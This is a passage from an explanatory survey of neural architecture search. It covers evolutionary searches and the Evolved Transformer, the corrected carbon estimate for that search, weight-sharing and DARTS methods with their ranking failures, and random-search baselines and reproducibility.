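Zoph and colleagues also ran a random search over the same cells. The controller's best network was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best one from random search, a smaller gap than in the 2016 work. They concluded that random search did reasonably well because they had constructed the search space well, so the result was partly due to human design.

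### Evolution

Other researchers at Google replaced the controller with mutation and selection. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) began with 1,000 single-layer networks without convolutions. A computer picked two at random, deleted the less accurate one, copied the other and mutated the copy. It then trained the copy and added it to the population. The eleven possible mutations included inserting a convolution, removing a skip connection and altering the learning rate. The copy kept its parent's weights wherever they still fit, so training accumulated over the generations.

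The best network from five evolutionary runs was 94.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the runs averaged 94.1%. The best hand-designed network of the time reached 96.7%, but evolution used no starting layout, fixed depth or final retraining. Inherited weights helped considerably, since a run without them reached only 92.2%.

As a control, the team chose parents and deletions at random, and reached only 87.3% accuracy in the same time on the same machines. That gap overstates the benefit of selection, because the random networks were mostly tiny and the machines spent most of their time setting them up. As a result, the control performed about 1/450 of the arithmetic of an average evolutionary run. Each run used 250 machines for "a few days", or at least several hundred machine-days.

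*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) then applied evolution to the NASNet cells. Its program keeps a population of 100 networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate, and either rewires one input of the copy or swaps one operation. It trains the copy from scratch and adds it to the population. It then deletes the oldest network in the whole population, however good it is, whereas the usual rule would delete the worst of the 25.

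This ageing rule guards against lucky scores, since chance in training sometimes gives a mediocre layout an excellent result. Suppose such a fluke ranks first. A draw of 25 includes it about 22% of the time, so it becomes a parent about 22 times over 100 cycles. The ageing rule then removes it, whereas under the usual rule it remains and, if nothing overtakes it in a search of 20,000 networks, will have more than 4,000 children. With ageing, a layout can last only by being copied, and every copy has to train well again. This explanation was the team's conjecture, but it is consistent with their small-scale tests, where ageing usually helped, and with an artificial problem in which noise was the only difficulty.

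They also made the first controlled comparison of search strategies for image classifiers. They ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with 20,000 networks per run and the same cells, data and training code. One run took 450 GPUs for about a week, or 3,150 GPU-days, so all 15 took about 47,000 GPU-days. Evolution was ahead early on and reached half its maximum accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning needed. By the end, evolution and reinforcement learning were about equally accurate, and both did better than random search. The evolved networks also needed less computation per image than those from reinforcement learning.

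The full-scale comparison of evolution and reinforcement learning covers only one search space and one dataset. Within those limits, the choice between them mattered mainly when a search had to stop early. It also made little difference to the final record on ImageNet. The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% accuracy, 0.1 points higher than NASNet-A at about the same size. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A more than fivefold, to 469 million weights, added another 1.1 points and set a new record of 83.9%.

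### The Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) moved from images to translation and tried to improve the Transformer, a hand-designed architecture from 2017 that underlies today's language models. The search space held about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ architectures. The search used evolution without the ageing rule and included the Transformer in the starting population, which the researchers found necessary for strong results.

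A single full training run took ten hours on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. To save time, the search trained each child only briefly at first. After a set number of children, it made the population's average score a hurdle that later children had to clear to be trained further. It then set a higher hurdle in the same way. Unlike Hyperband, which fixes its candidates before the first round, the search could keep evolving new ones from the survivors. Of 15,000 children, more than 13,000 failed at the first hurdle. The whole search took 979 million training steps, whereas training every child fully would have taken 3.6 billion.

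The Evolved Transformer set a record for English-to-German translation, scoring 29.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. It matched the large version of the original Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights, and at a size suitable for phones it beat the original by 0.7 points.

The advantage was small at full size. *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.2 for a retrained plain Transformer and 29.7 for a network found by random search among the parts of one larger model. The training methods differed, so the scores can't be used to rank the searches themselves, but they make a large benefit from evolution unlikely on this task.

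| Search | Processors | Days | Networks trained | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller search (2016) | 800 GPUs | 28 | 12,800 | 22,400 |
| Evolution from a single layer (2017) | 250 machines | "a few" | not given | at least several hundred |
| NASNet (2017) | 500 GPUs | 4 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet (2018), one run | 450 GPUs | 7 | 20,000 | 3,150 |
| Evolved Transformer (2019) | 200 TPUs | 6.8 | 15,000 | 1,360 |

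The last column gives only a rough ranking, because the chips differ in speed. For example, NASNet and AmoebaNet trained the same number of networks, but the NASNet search used newer GPUs. Few university groups had the computing power to repeat any of these experiments, and from 2018 many researchers turned to methods that train one shared set of weights for all candidate networks.

### The carbon estimate

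*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) raised that problem of access and estimated the emissions from several language systems, including 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO₂ equivalent for the search behind the Evolved Transformer. CO₂ equivalent counts all greenhouse gases by their warming effect. An average American car, with its fuel, accounts for 126,000 pounds over its life, so newspapers reported that training an AI model emits as much as five cars. The same table lists an estimate of 192 pounds for one ordinary training run of the large Transformer.

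So and colleagues had published the number of training steps but not the energy used. Strubell and colleagues therefore multiplied the 979 million steps by the time the large Transformer takes per step on eight GPUs, which gave 274,120 hours. They then multiplied the hours by the machines' power draw (1,515 watts), by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and by the average emissions per unit of American electricity.

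Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the figure from Google's records. Most of the team worked at Google, and all three inventors of the Evolved Transformer were on it. They found that 200 TPUs had run for 6.8 days at an average of 208 watts each. With an overhead factor of 1.10, that makes 7.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) and 3.2 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. Readers can trace the difference between the two figures step by step in the paper's appendices.

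| Correction | Divide by | Tonnes remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 284 |
| The search trained the smaller version of the Transformer | 2.3 | 122 |
| Each step used an eighth of the data, on one chip instead of eight | 8 | 15.2 |
| TPUs did more work per watt than the assumed GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Google's data centre had lower overheads | 1.44 | 3.2 |
| Local electricity was about as dirty as the American average | 1.0 | 3.2 |

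The first two corrections multiply to 18.7 and fix a mistake. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-size models, when it had used a smaller model as a proxy. The other corrections bring the total to 88, but they reflect a difference in scenario. Strubell and colleagues had set out to estimate the emissions from GPUs in an average American data centre, and Google used neither GPUs nor an average data centre. Their estimate was therefore 88 times what Google actually emitted, but only a factor of 18.7 was due to error.

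The factor of 18.7 may be somewhat too high, because Strubell and colleagues underestimated the power each GPU used. They allowed 189 watts, but Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271 watts on models of this type. At that power, the search would have emitted about 22 tonnes in an average data centre, and the original estimate would be 13 times too high.

The description of the search that So and colleagues published was easy to misread. They wrote that they could not find a proxy task that predicted performance on the full translation task well enough, meaning that training on part of the data, or stopping very early, had not worked. A reader could reasonably conclude that they had used no proxy at all. Patterson and colleagues concede that the necessary details were scattered over several subsections.

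Strubell and colleagues did have the right duration, however. A separate row of their table gives 32,623 hours on a TPU, within ten hours of Google's later figure. They calculated it from the smaller model's training time, which the Evolved Transformer paper states. They left the emissions in that row blank because Google had not published the power draw of its TPUs. The famous emissions figure came from the GPU row, where they used the speed of the large model. The inconsistency was theirs, but they would not have needed an estimate if Google had published the energy used. Both teams recommended that researchers publish such figures, and Patterson and colleagues thank Emma Strubell for suggestions on their paper.

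According to the two rows, the search would have cost about $44,000 to $147,000 at cloud rates on TPUs, and about $0.9 million to $3.2 million on the GPUs assumed in the mistaken estimate.

### Whether reuse repays a search

Patterson and colleagues also objected to counting the search's emissions against every model. They argued that a search is done once for a given kind of task and search space, much as an engineer might optimise a light bulb on a supercomputer once and then manufacture millions. They calculated that building Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, on the Evolved Transformer instead of the plain Transformer saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search produced.

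That estimate of the saving may be too high. Meena's training emitted 96.4 tonnes, so the calculation implies 145 tonnes for a plain Transformer, a saving of a third. But Patterson and colleagues report that on translation the Evolved Transformer saved only 25% of the energy on TPUs and 16% on GPUs. Even a 16% saving on Meena would be about 19 tonnes, nearly six times what the search emitted.

For smaller models the argument is much weaker. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) state in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that architecture search is a net gain "if the discovered model is trained more than a few times". Their earlier figures do not support this as a general rule. Training the translation model on TPUs took about 40 kilowatt-hours with the plain Transformer and 30 with the evolved one. At a saving of 10 kilowatt-hours per run, recovering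 the 7.5 megawatt-hours used by the search would take about 750 runs. A single run with the same 25% saving would recover that energy only if training the plain version took 30 megawatt-hours.

The more efficient the architecture a search finds, the fewer runs are needed to save the energy the search used. A later search used 6.2 MWh and found Primer, which Patterson and colleagues describe as 4.2 times faster than the original Transformer at equal quality. If energy falls in proportion to time, about 200 runs of the translation model would save 6.2 MWh.

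Patterson and colleagues report a saving for only one large model, Meena, which two inventors of the Evolved Transformer, David So and Quoc Le, helped to build. Meena is therefore weak evidence of how often other groups reuse a searched design. The 7.5 MWh also excludes the preliminary experiments and the other searches that So and colleagues ran to compare methods. A full account would weigh the savings from successful designs against the energy used by every search, including those that produced nothing useful. Patterson and colleagues note that researchers rarely, if ever, report all the resources used to develop a model.

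*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces the fame of the five-car figure to a tweet by one of the 2019 authors, which spread widely on social media before news outlets picked it up. People have since taken an estimate for one unusual search as the footprint of AI training in general, although the 2019 paper also reported training runs that emitted as little as 26 pounds. Nine of the 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that the team examined in April 2025 still repeated the claim about five cars. The 2025 paper itself gives the 284 tonnes and leaves out the correction.

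They also observe that developers of recent language models often report more than five cars' worth of emissions. Google reports 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models. Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its whole Llama 3 family, which is 40 times the mistaken estimate and about 3,500 times the corrected one. Of the training runs they list, Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in 2025, used the most energy, at 3,500 MWh. That is about 470 times what the search for the Evolved Transformer used.

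Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the total carbon footprint of training would shrink within the decade if developers adopted efficient models, chips and data centres. Meta's later figure for the Llama 3 family is about 20 times the 552 tonnes estimated for GPT-3 in 2020, but it covers several models, so the two are not directly comparable, and neither shows whether the total footprint has shrunk. Luccioni and colleagues found that direct reporting peaked in 2022, when 10% of notable new models came with some figure for energy or emissions. By early 2025, most had no data from which an outsider could estimate one, so the largest training runs of 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare with earlier ones.

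## Weight sharing and differentiable architecture search

Google's large searches trained thousands of networks, took one score from each and discarded the trained weights. In 2018 several groups cut the computation needed for architecture search about a thousandfold by letting all the candidate networks share one set of weights.

### One network that contains all the candidates

Suppose a network has ten positions, each of which can hold a 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 convolution or a pooling step. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible networks. A single large network with all three operations at every position contains every candidate but has only 30 operations. Researchers call such a network a supernet or one-shot model. To score a candidate, the program switches off the operations that the candidate lacks and measures the accuracy of what remains, using the supernet's existing weights. Adding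 another position would triple the number of candidates but add only three operations to train.

Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, combined a supernet with the controller from Google's earlier searches. Their method, ENAS, pursues two goals in turn:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P(\cdot;\theta)}\,L_{\text{train}}(w,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P(\cdot;\theta)}\,R(w,a).$$

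Here *a* is an architecture generated by a controller with weights *θ*, *w* is the set of shared weights, and *R* is the accuracy on a batch of validation images. In the first phase, the program keeps the controller fixed and makes one pass through the training data. For each batch, it samples one architecture and updates only the shared weights that this architecture uses. In the second phase, the program keeps the shared weights fixed and trains the controller for about 2,000 steps with REINFORCE. After many rounds, it samples several architectures, scores each on a single batch and retrains the best from scratch.

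The search for a pair of cells took 11.5 hours on one GPU. The resulting network had a test error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, against 2.65% for a NASNet-A of similar size. As evidence that the controller mattered, Pham and colleagues report that a random pair of cells had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for theirs under the same training. But they drew only one random pair, which is weak evidence about random cells in general.

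### Search without a controller

In *Understanding and Simplifying One-Shot Architecture Search* (2018), Bender, Kindermans and colleagues dropped the controller. They trained a supernet, used its weights to score about 20,000 random architectures, and retrained some of the best. Scoring took about 15 seconds per architecture, or 80 GPU-hours in all.

Operations that always train together come to depend on one another, so removing even an unimportant one can ruin the predictions. To prevent this, Bender and colleagues switched off random parts of the supernet during training. They dropped each of an operation's *k* inputs with probability *r*<sup>1/*k*</sup>, which keeps the chance of losing all of them at *r*. With *r* = 0.05, an operation with two inputs loses each one 22% of the time, and an operation with seven loses each one 65% of the time. The rate needed careful tuning because most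 candidates scored very badly when it was too low, and their scores differed little when it was too high.

With shared weights, the candidates' accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. When trained separately for a short time, they all scored between 92.0% and 94.5%. The shared-weight scores therefore did not predict the candidates' actual accuracy, but they ranked the candidates in nearly the right order. Bender and colleagues attribute the wide range to the supernet's reliance on its most useful operations, which makes candidates without those operations very inaccurate until they are trained separately.

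After full training, ten of the top-scoring architectures were about half a point more accurate than ten random ones, but they had 1.6 times as many weights. The team then looked for small architectures with high scores. These had fewer weights than the random ones and were nearly as accurate as the top group. A network with every operation switched on was slightly more accurate still. In this space, the search mostly removed parts that added little to a network's accuracy.

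### DARTS

ENAS and one-shot search both test one architecture at a time, so the validation loss has no gradient with respect to the architecture. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, obtained one by blending the options. In a DARTS supernet, each connection applies all its candidate operations to its input *x* and adds up the results:

$$\bar o(x)=\sum_k p_k\,o_k(x),\qquad p_k=\frac{\exp(\alpha_k)}{\sum_j\exp(\alpha_j)}.$$

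Each operation *o<sub>k</sub>* has an adjustable score *α<sub>k</sub>*, and a softmax turns the scores into mixing weights *p<sub>k</sub>*.

A connection might have scores of 1.0 for a convolution, 0.5 for a skip connection and 0 for pooling. The exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, so the mixing weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If the three operations output 2, −1 and 4 at one position in the image, the mixture outputs 1.45. If a lower output there would reduce the validation loss, gradient descent raises the score of the skip connection, whose output is below the mixture's, and lowers the other two.

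If the search stopped at the original scores, DARTS would keep the convolution and delete the other two operations, which hold 49% of the mixing weight. The output would rise from 1.45 to 2, and every later layer would receive an input it had not been trained on. The full cell loses far more, keeping only eight of its 112 candidate operations. It has 14 connections with eight candidates each, including "zero", which means no connection, and each of the four inner nodes keeps only its two strongest inputs.

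The scores *α* take the place of *λ* in the nested formula for architecture search. Solving the inner problem exactly would mean retraining the supernet after every change to the scores. DARTS instead approximates the trained weights by a single trial step of size *ξ*:

$$w'=w-\xi\,\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha).$$

The program alternates between a step on the scores, using half of the training photographs as validation data, and a step on the weights, using the other half. By the chain rule, the gradient for the scores is

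$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}(w',\alpha)-\xi\,\nabla^2_{\alpha,w}L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)\,\nabla_{w'}L_{\text{val}}(w',\alpha).$$

The first term is the direct effect of the scores on the validation loss. The second is their indirect effect, since a different mixture trains the weights differently. It contains a matrix with an entry for every pair of a score and a weight, which is too large to compute. Liu and colleagues estimate the product of this matrix and the last gradient by moving the weights a small distance *ε* in each direction:

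$$\frac{\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{train}}(w^+,\alpha)-\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{train}}(w^-,\alpha)}{2\varepsilon},\qquad w^{\pm}=w\pm\varepsilon\,\nabla_{w'}L_{\text{val}}(w',\alpha).$$

This is the second-order version of DARTS. The cheaper first-order version sets *ξ* to zero, which removes the second term.

An example from the paper, with one weight and one score, shows what the second term does. Let the training loss be (*w* − *α*)² and the validation loss *αw* − 2*α* + 1. Training sets *w* equal to *α*, which makes the validation loss (*α* − 1)², so the best score is 1. Suppose that *α* and *w* are both 2. The first-order gradient is *w* − 2 = 0, so a first-order search does not move. With *ξ* = 0.5, the second term adds −0.5 × (−2) × 2 = 2, which is the exact slope of (*α* − 1)² at *α* = 2 and moves the score towards 1.

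On CIFAR-10, the second-order version reached an error of 2.76%, against 3.00% for the first-order version and 3.29% for the best of 24 random cells. When Liu and colleagues fitted the scores and weights to the same images, instead of using separate validation data for the scores, the error rose to 3.56% or 4.16%, depending on the procedure. Both results are worse than random search.

### The fall in cost

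| Search | GPU-days | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2.65 |
| AmoebaNet-B | 3,150 | 2.8 | 2.55 |
| ENAS | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| DARTS, first order | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.00 |
| DARTS, second order | 4 | 3.3 | 2.76 |

All five networks used cutout during training. The searches ran on different GPUs, so the reductions in GPU time, from 500-fold to about 6,000-fold, are approximate. The four GPU-days for DARTS cover four one-day searches. Choosing among the four resulting cells took another GPU-day, and training the final network took 1.5. The searches that used less GPU time did not produce more accurate networks. On ImageNet, with networks small enough for phones, the DARTS cell had an error of 26.7%, compared with 26.0% for NASNet-A and 24.3% for the best AmoebaNet.

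DARTS needs a lot of memory, because training a mixture requires storing the output of every operation in it. In *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), Zhao, Dong and colleagues found that a plain DARTS search over Transformers soon exceeded a GPU's memory. They used layers whose inputs can be recomputed from their outputs, which roughly halved the memory but made each step about a third slower. One search took 40 hours on eight GPUs, or 13 GPU-days, and cost about $1,250, compared with at least $44,000 for the Evolved Transformer's search. The resulting network scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation. At a similar size, the Evolved Transformer scored 28.2 and the plain Transformer 27.7. Zhao and colleagues also tried a supernet that sampled one operation at a time, which saves memory too, but the best network from that search scored only 18.7.

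### Wrong rankings

Every method that scores candidates with shared weights relies on those scores to rank the candidates roughly correctly. In *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption and whether the searches beat random choice. They examined ENAS, DARTS and NAO, which learns to predict accuracy from a numerical description of a cell and follows the gradient of its prediction. They ran each method ten times and trained every resulting network in full. For comparison, they trained ten architectures drawn at random, with no selection among them.

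| Method | CIFAR-10 error (%) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 3.21 | 59.88 |
| DARTS | 3.38 | 60.61 |
| NAO | 3.14 | 61.99 |
| Random choice | 3.56 | 60.13 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that leading methods do no better on average than random choice. Their figures support this for text, where NAO did significantly worse than random choice and ENAS and DARTS did about the same. The conclusion is too strong for photographs, where ENAS and NAO each cut the error by a statistically significant amount, about a tenth. The gain for DARTS was not significant, and its results varied considerably from run to run. The DARTS cell that Liu and colleagues had published was more accurate than any of the ten from the new runs.

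To check the rankings, the team needed search spaces in which they knew how well each architecture performed. They trained all 32 recurrent cells of a very small space ten times each, and for image cells they used the stored results of NAS-Bench-101. They measured agreement by Kendall's *τ*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the recurrent cells *τ* averaged −0.004, so the shared weights ordered pairs no better than chance. For image cells it was 0.195, or about 60% of pairs in the right order. Smaller image cells gave better rankings, with a *τ* of 0.441 for cells of three nodes. More candidates share each weight in a larger space, so this pattern suggests that sharing caused the poor rankings.

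The team then gave ENAS and NAO the stored accuracies in place of shared-weight scores. The average accuracy of ENAS's cells rose from 91.8% to 93.5%, and the chance that its best cell from ten runs would beat the best of ten random draws rose from 7% to 90%. The ENAS controller could evidently search well when it had accurate scores.

A plausible reason for the wrong rankings is that one set of weights has to serve many networks. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) argues that sharing keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance, because the best architecture may need weights of a particular size or structure.

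A year earlier, Bender and colleagues had found that shared weights ranked architectures almost correctly. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that Bender's team randomly dropped paths, which ENAS and DARTS do not do, and tested only a sample of architectures. The choice of sample probably matters too, because the team drew equally from every level of shared-weight accuracy and so included many poor candidates that were easy to tell apart. Shared weights can rule out bad architectures but cannot pick the best. Among the top candidates, those with shared-weight accuracies of 80% to 85% averaged 94.1% when trained separately, and those above 90% averaged 94.4%.

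Two proposed fixes are to train all paths equally often and to divide the search space among several supernets so that fewer candidates share each weight. Sampling architectures uniformly is not enough by itself, because Yu and colleagues had already done so when they measured these rankings.

### The drift towards skip connections

Another weakness of DARTS is that it tends to fill its cells with skip connections, which have no weights and compute nothing. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, using reduced versions of the original search space. In one, S2, each connection could be only a convolution or a skip connection. DARTS chose mostly skip connections, and the network's error on CIFAR-10 was 4.85%. In another, S4, the alternative to convolution was random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of the eight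 operations in a cell.

The supernet's validation error kept falling while the selected cells got worse. In a search space small enough that all 81 architectures could be evaluated, DARTS came close to the best one and then moved away from it after about 40 epochs.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, argue that the drift is a natural result of training the supernet well. In their account, all the connections in a cell estimate the same ideal output, each refining the estimates of those before it. As evidence, they swapped two connections in every cell of a trained supernet, and accuracy fell only from 88% to 81%. Swapping layers in VGG, an older network without skip connections, cut accuracy from 93% to 10%.

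If this account is right, the input to a connection is already a good estimate, usually better than the output of a single convolution. Suppose the input's error has a variance of 1, the convolution's error has a variance of 3, and the two errors are independent. The mixture with the smallest error gives the skip connection a weight of 0.75 and the convolution 0.25. The mixture's error variance is 0.75, lower than that of either operation alone, so the convolution is useful despite its low weight. A network made mostly of skip connections would lack the convolutions needed to produce good estimates.

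Zela and colleagues' first fix was to stop the search early. They tracked how sharply the validation loss curves as the scores change, measured by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. In one search space, this curvature correlated at 0.87 with the test error of the selected architectures. Their program stops when the curvature has risen by more than a third in five epochs, and returns the architecture from five epochs earlier. Average error fell in all 12 combinations of four search spaces and three datasets.

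### From the mixture to the final network

Liu and colleagues had already warned that the mixture and the final network might differ. Zela and colleagues linked this gap to the curvature of the validation loss around the trained scores. Keeping one operation per connection moves the mixing weights abruptly to 0 or 1, which does little harm if the loss is nearly flat there but can make accuracy collapse if it curves sharply. In their measurements, accuracy never dropped much when curvature was low.

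Their second repair was to penalize large weights more heavily during the search, which keeps the curvature low. They ran four searches with different penalties and kept the best cell. This brought no gain in the original CIFAR-10 space, for which Liu and colleagues had tuned DARTS (2.95% error, against 2.91% for the original method). On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the error fell from 20.6% to 18.0%. The repaired method beat random search with shared weights in eight of the 12 reduced tests, while the original DARTS did so in three.

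Wang and colleagues trained the supernet as before but changed how operations are selected from it. In S2, the skip connection scored higher than the convolution on 12 of 14 connections, but the supernet worked better with the convolution on seven of the 14. They therefore ignored the scores. Their program picks a connection, removes each operation in turn and keeps the one whose removal lowers validation accuracy most. It trains the supernet for five more epochs before moving to the next connection.

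In the original space, this cut the average error of first-order DARTS from 3.00% to 2.61% and took 0.8 GPU-days in total. The extra training accounts for part of the gain, since the same procedure with selection by score reached 2.85%.

The two papers list the same DARTS results for the reduced CIFAR-10 spaces, which allows a comparison of the repairs (errors in per cent):

| Space | DARTS | Heavier penalty | Removal test | Removal test, equal mixing weights |
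|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (two preselected operations) | 3.84 | 2.78 | 3.50 | 2.86 |
| S2 (convolution or skip) | 4.85 | 3.31 | 2.79 | 2.59 |
| S3 (convolution, skip or zero) | 3.34 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 2.52 |
| S4 (convolution or noise) | 7.20 | 3.56 | 2.64 | 2.58 |

Both repairs prevented the worst failures. The removal test did better on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 each repair did better in two of the four search spaces.

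For the last column, Wang and colleagues fixed all the mixing weights as equal, so the supernet learned no scores. The results were as good as or better than those with learned scores in three of the four spaces. In the original space, learned scores helped, with an error of 2.61%, compared with 2.87% for equal weights. In NAS-Bench-201, another benchmark of stored results, the error was 45.7% with ordinary DARTS, 11.9% with the removal test, and 6.2% with the removal test and equal mixing weights. Much of the benefit of a DARTS supernet therefore seems to come from sharing weights, and less from the gradient on the architecture that gave the method its name.

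### Shared weights in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use and teach both approaches. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) explains differentiable search through DARTS, and several recent applications use a supernet and test how well it ranks architectures. *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026), which uses a supernet to design a model of students' knowledge, compares the supernet's ranking of 50 random architectures with their ranking after separate training and finds a rank correlation close to 1 on one measure of accuracy.

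*Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) makes the same check on 150 Transformers for each medical task. The ranking was informative, but its quality varied by task. The paper also shows that if pretraining takes time *T*<sub>pre</sub> and fine-tuning takes *T*<sub>ft</sub>, training *N* candidates separately takes *N*(*T*<sub>pre</sub> + *T*<sub>ft</sub>), while using a supernet takes only *T*<sub>pre</sub> + *N* *T*<sub>ft</sub>. Sharing therefore saves the most time in large searches.

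*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) describes an alternative to the supernet: a score that takes about two seconds per architecture to compute and involves no training.

M and Joseph (2026), in *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search*, try to make the shared weights themselves more accurate. A filter that suits one input to an operation may not suit another, so they add a small correction to the common filter *W* for each input *i*, giving *W* + *A<sub>i</sub>B<sub>i</sub>*. The matrices *A<sub>i</sub>* and *B<sub>i</sub>* have few adjustable numbers, so most of the filter remains shared. The search took 1.48 GPU-days on a newer chip, and the final network misclassified 2.22% of the test photographs. It has 87 million weights, 26 times as many as the DARTS network, so the lower error does not show that its cell is better. M and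 Joseph also trained the five top-scoring cells separately for 50 epochs before choosing one, and their ranking changed again.

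## Random-search baselines and reproducibility

Papers on architecture search usually report the accuracy of the best network found. High accuracy may come from the search strategy, but it may also come from a search space full of good networks, a better training recipe, a longer search or luck. To show that the strategy works, researchers have to compare it with random search in the same space, with the same budget and training recipe, and repeat both searches with several random seeds (the numbers that fix chance events such as the initial weights). Few papers did all this before 2019.

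### The best of *n* random draws

Suppose a program draws *n* networks at random, trains them all and keeps the best. Give every network in the space a rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The rank of a random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so the chance that all *n* draws rank below *u* is *uⁿ*. The expected rank of the best draw is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1-u^n)\,du = 1-\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

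The best of ten randomly drawn networks has an expected quantile of 0.91 in the search space, and the best of 100 has one of 0.99. A strategy that trains 100 networks and returns one from the top 1% has therefore done no better than random search. In practice random search does slightly worse than these figures, because noisy validation scores sometimes rank the wrong network first.

A search method can also look better than another only because it sampled more networks. In *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*, Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) repeatedly drew one sample of 100 networks and another of 1,000 from the same pool of trained networks. The larger sample contained the better top network in 90% of trials, about what chance predicts, since it held 1,000 of the 1,100 networks drawn. Training one network with many seeds and reporting only the top score inflates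 the result in the same way, whether a person or an AI agent does it.

Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, distinguish random search from random sampling, which draws a single network and returns it untested, with an expected rank of only 0.5. A strategy that cannot beat random sampling has learned nothing useful, and even one that does may perform worse than random search given the same compute. Yu and colleagues compared ENAS, DARTS and NAO with random sampling, which is easier to beat than random search.

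### Random search against ENAS and DARTS

The random baselines in the ENAS and DARTS papers had included only one to 24 architectures. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a realistic budget. Their first baseline used ASHA, a version of successive halving. It drew cells at random from the DARTS space, trained each for one epoch, and repeatedly gave the best quarter four times as much training, up to 300 epochs. This let it try more than 700 networks on CIFAR-10 and more than 300 on Penn Treebank.

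Their second baseline trained a supernet on random architectures, one per batch, and used the shared weights to score thousands more.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error, average (%) | CIFAR-10 error, best seed (%) | GPU-days (CIFAR-10) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | not given | 2.89 | 0.5 | 56.3 |
| Random search, early stopping | 3.03 | 2.85 | 9 | 56.4 |
| Random search, shared weights | 2.85 | 2.71 | 9.7 | 55.5 |
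| DARTS, rerun | 2.78 | 2.62 | 10 | 55.9 |

Li and Talwalkar conclude that random search with early stopping does at least as well as ENAS. The evidence for this is weak on photographs. The 2.85% error is the best of ten training runs of one network, which averaged 3.03%, and random search used far more computation than the half-day reported for one ENAS search. However, the network found by random search had fewer than half as many weights as the ENAS network. The evidence is stronger on text, because Li and Talwalkar could not reach the published perplexity of 56.3 with the ENAS cell and code, and Liu and colleagues had measured 58.6 for ENAS.

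DARTS still beat random search with early stopping on both tasks. This comparison is fairer because both methods used the same search space and training recipe, and nearly the same budget. But it rests on one full run of each method, and results varied a good deal between runs. When Li and Talwalkar repeated random search with shared weights on text, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, a change twice as large as DARTS's lead over random search with early stopping.

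On photographs, six runs of random search with shared weights averaged 2.92% error, about three quarters of the way from the old random baseline of 3.29% to DARTS. This may slightly overstate the method's performance, because Li and Talwalkar tried five settings and compared them by test error. Still, most of DARTS's apparent advantage over random search came from the weakness of the earlier baseline.

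Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences in 2018 and 2019. Repeating an experiment exactly requires the search code, the training code for the final network, a record of any hyperparameter tuning, and the seeds. Six papers came with both the search code and the training code, one with only the training code, and five with neither. None came with seeds, so none was exactly reproducible.

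By a looser standard, a result is reproducible if a fresh run gives a similar one. DARTS met this standard on CIFAR-10, with an error of 2.78% compared with the published 2.76%. This surprised Li and Talwalkar because the intermediate rankings were so unstable. Of the four cells from their DARTS searches, the one that ranked first after 100 epochs of training ranked last after 600.

### The effect of the training recipe

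In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019), Yang, Esperança and Carlucci compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each method, they took eight networks found by its searches and eight random ones from the same search space, and trained them all with that method's own recipe. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched networks were less accurate on average than the random ones. Only PDARTS, a variant of DARTS, beat random sampling on all five datasets. The methods' settings came from CIFAR-10, which may explain some of the failures on other datasets, but even on CIFAR-10 the largest gain over random sampling was 0.69 percentage points.

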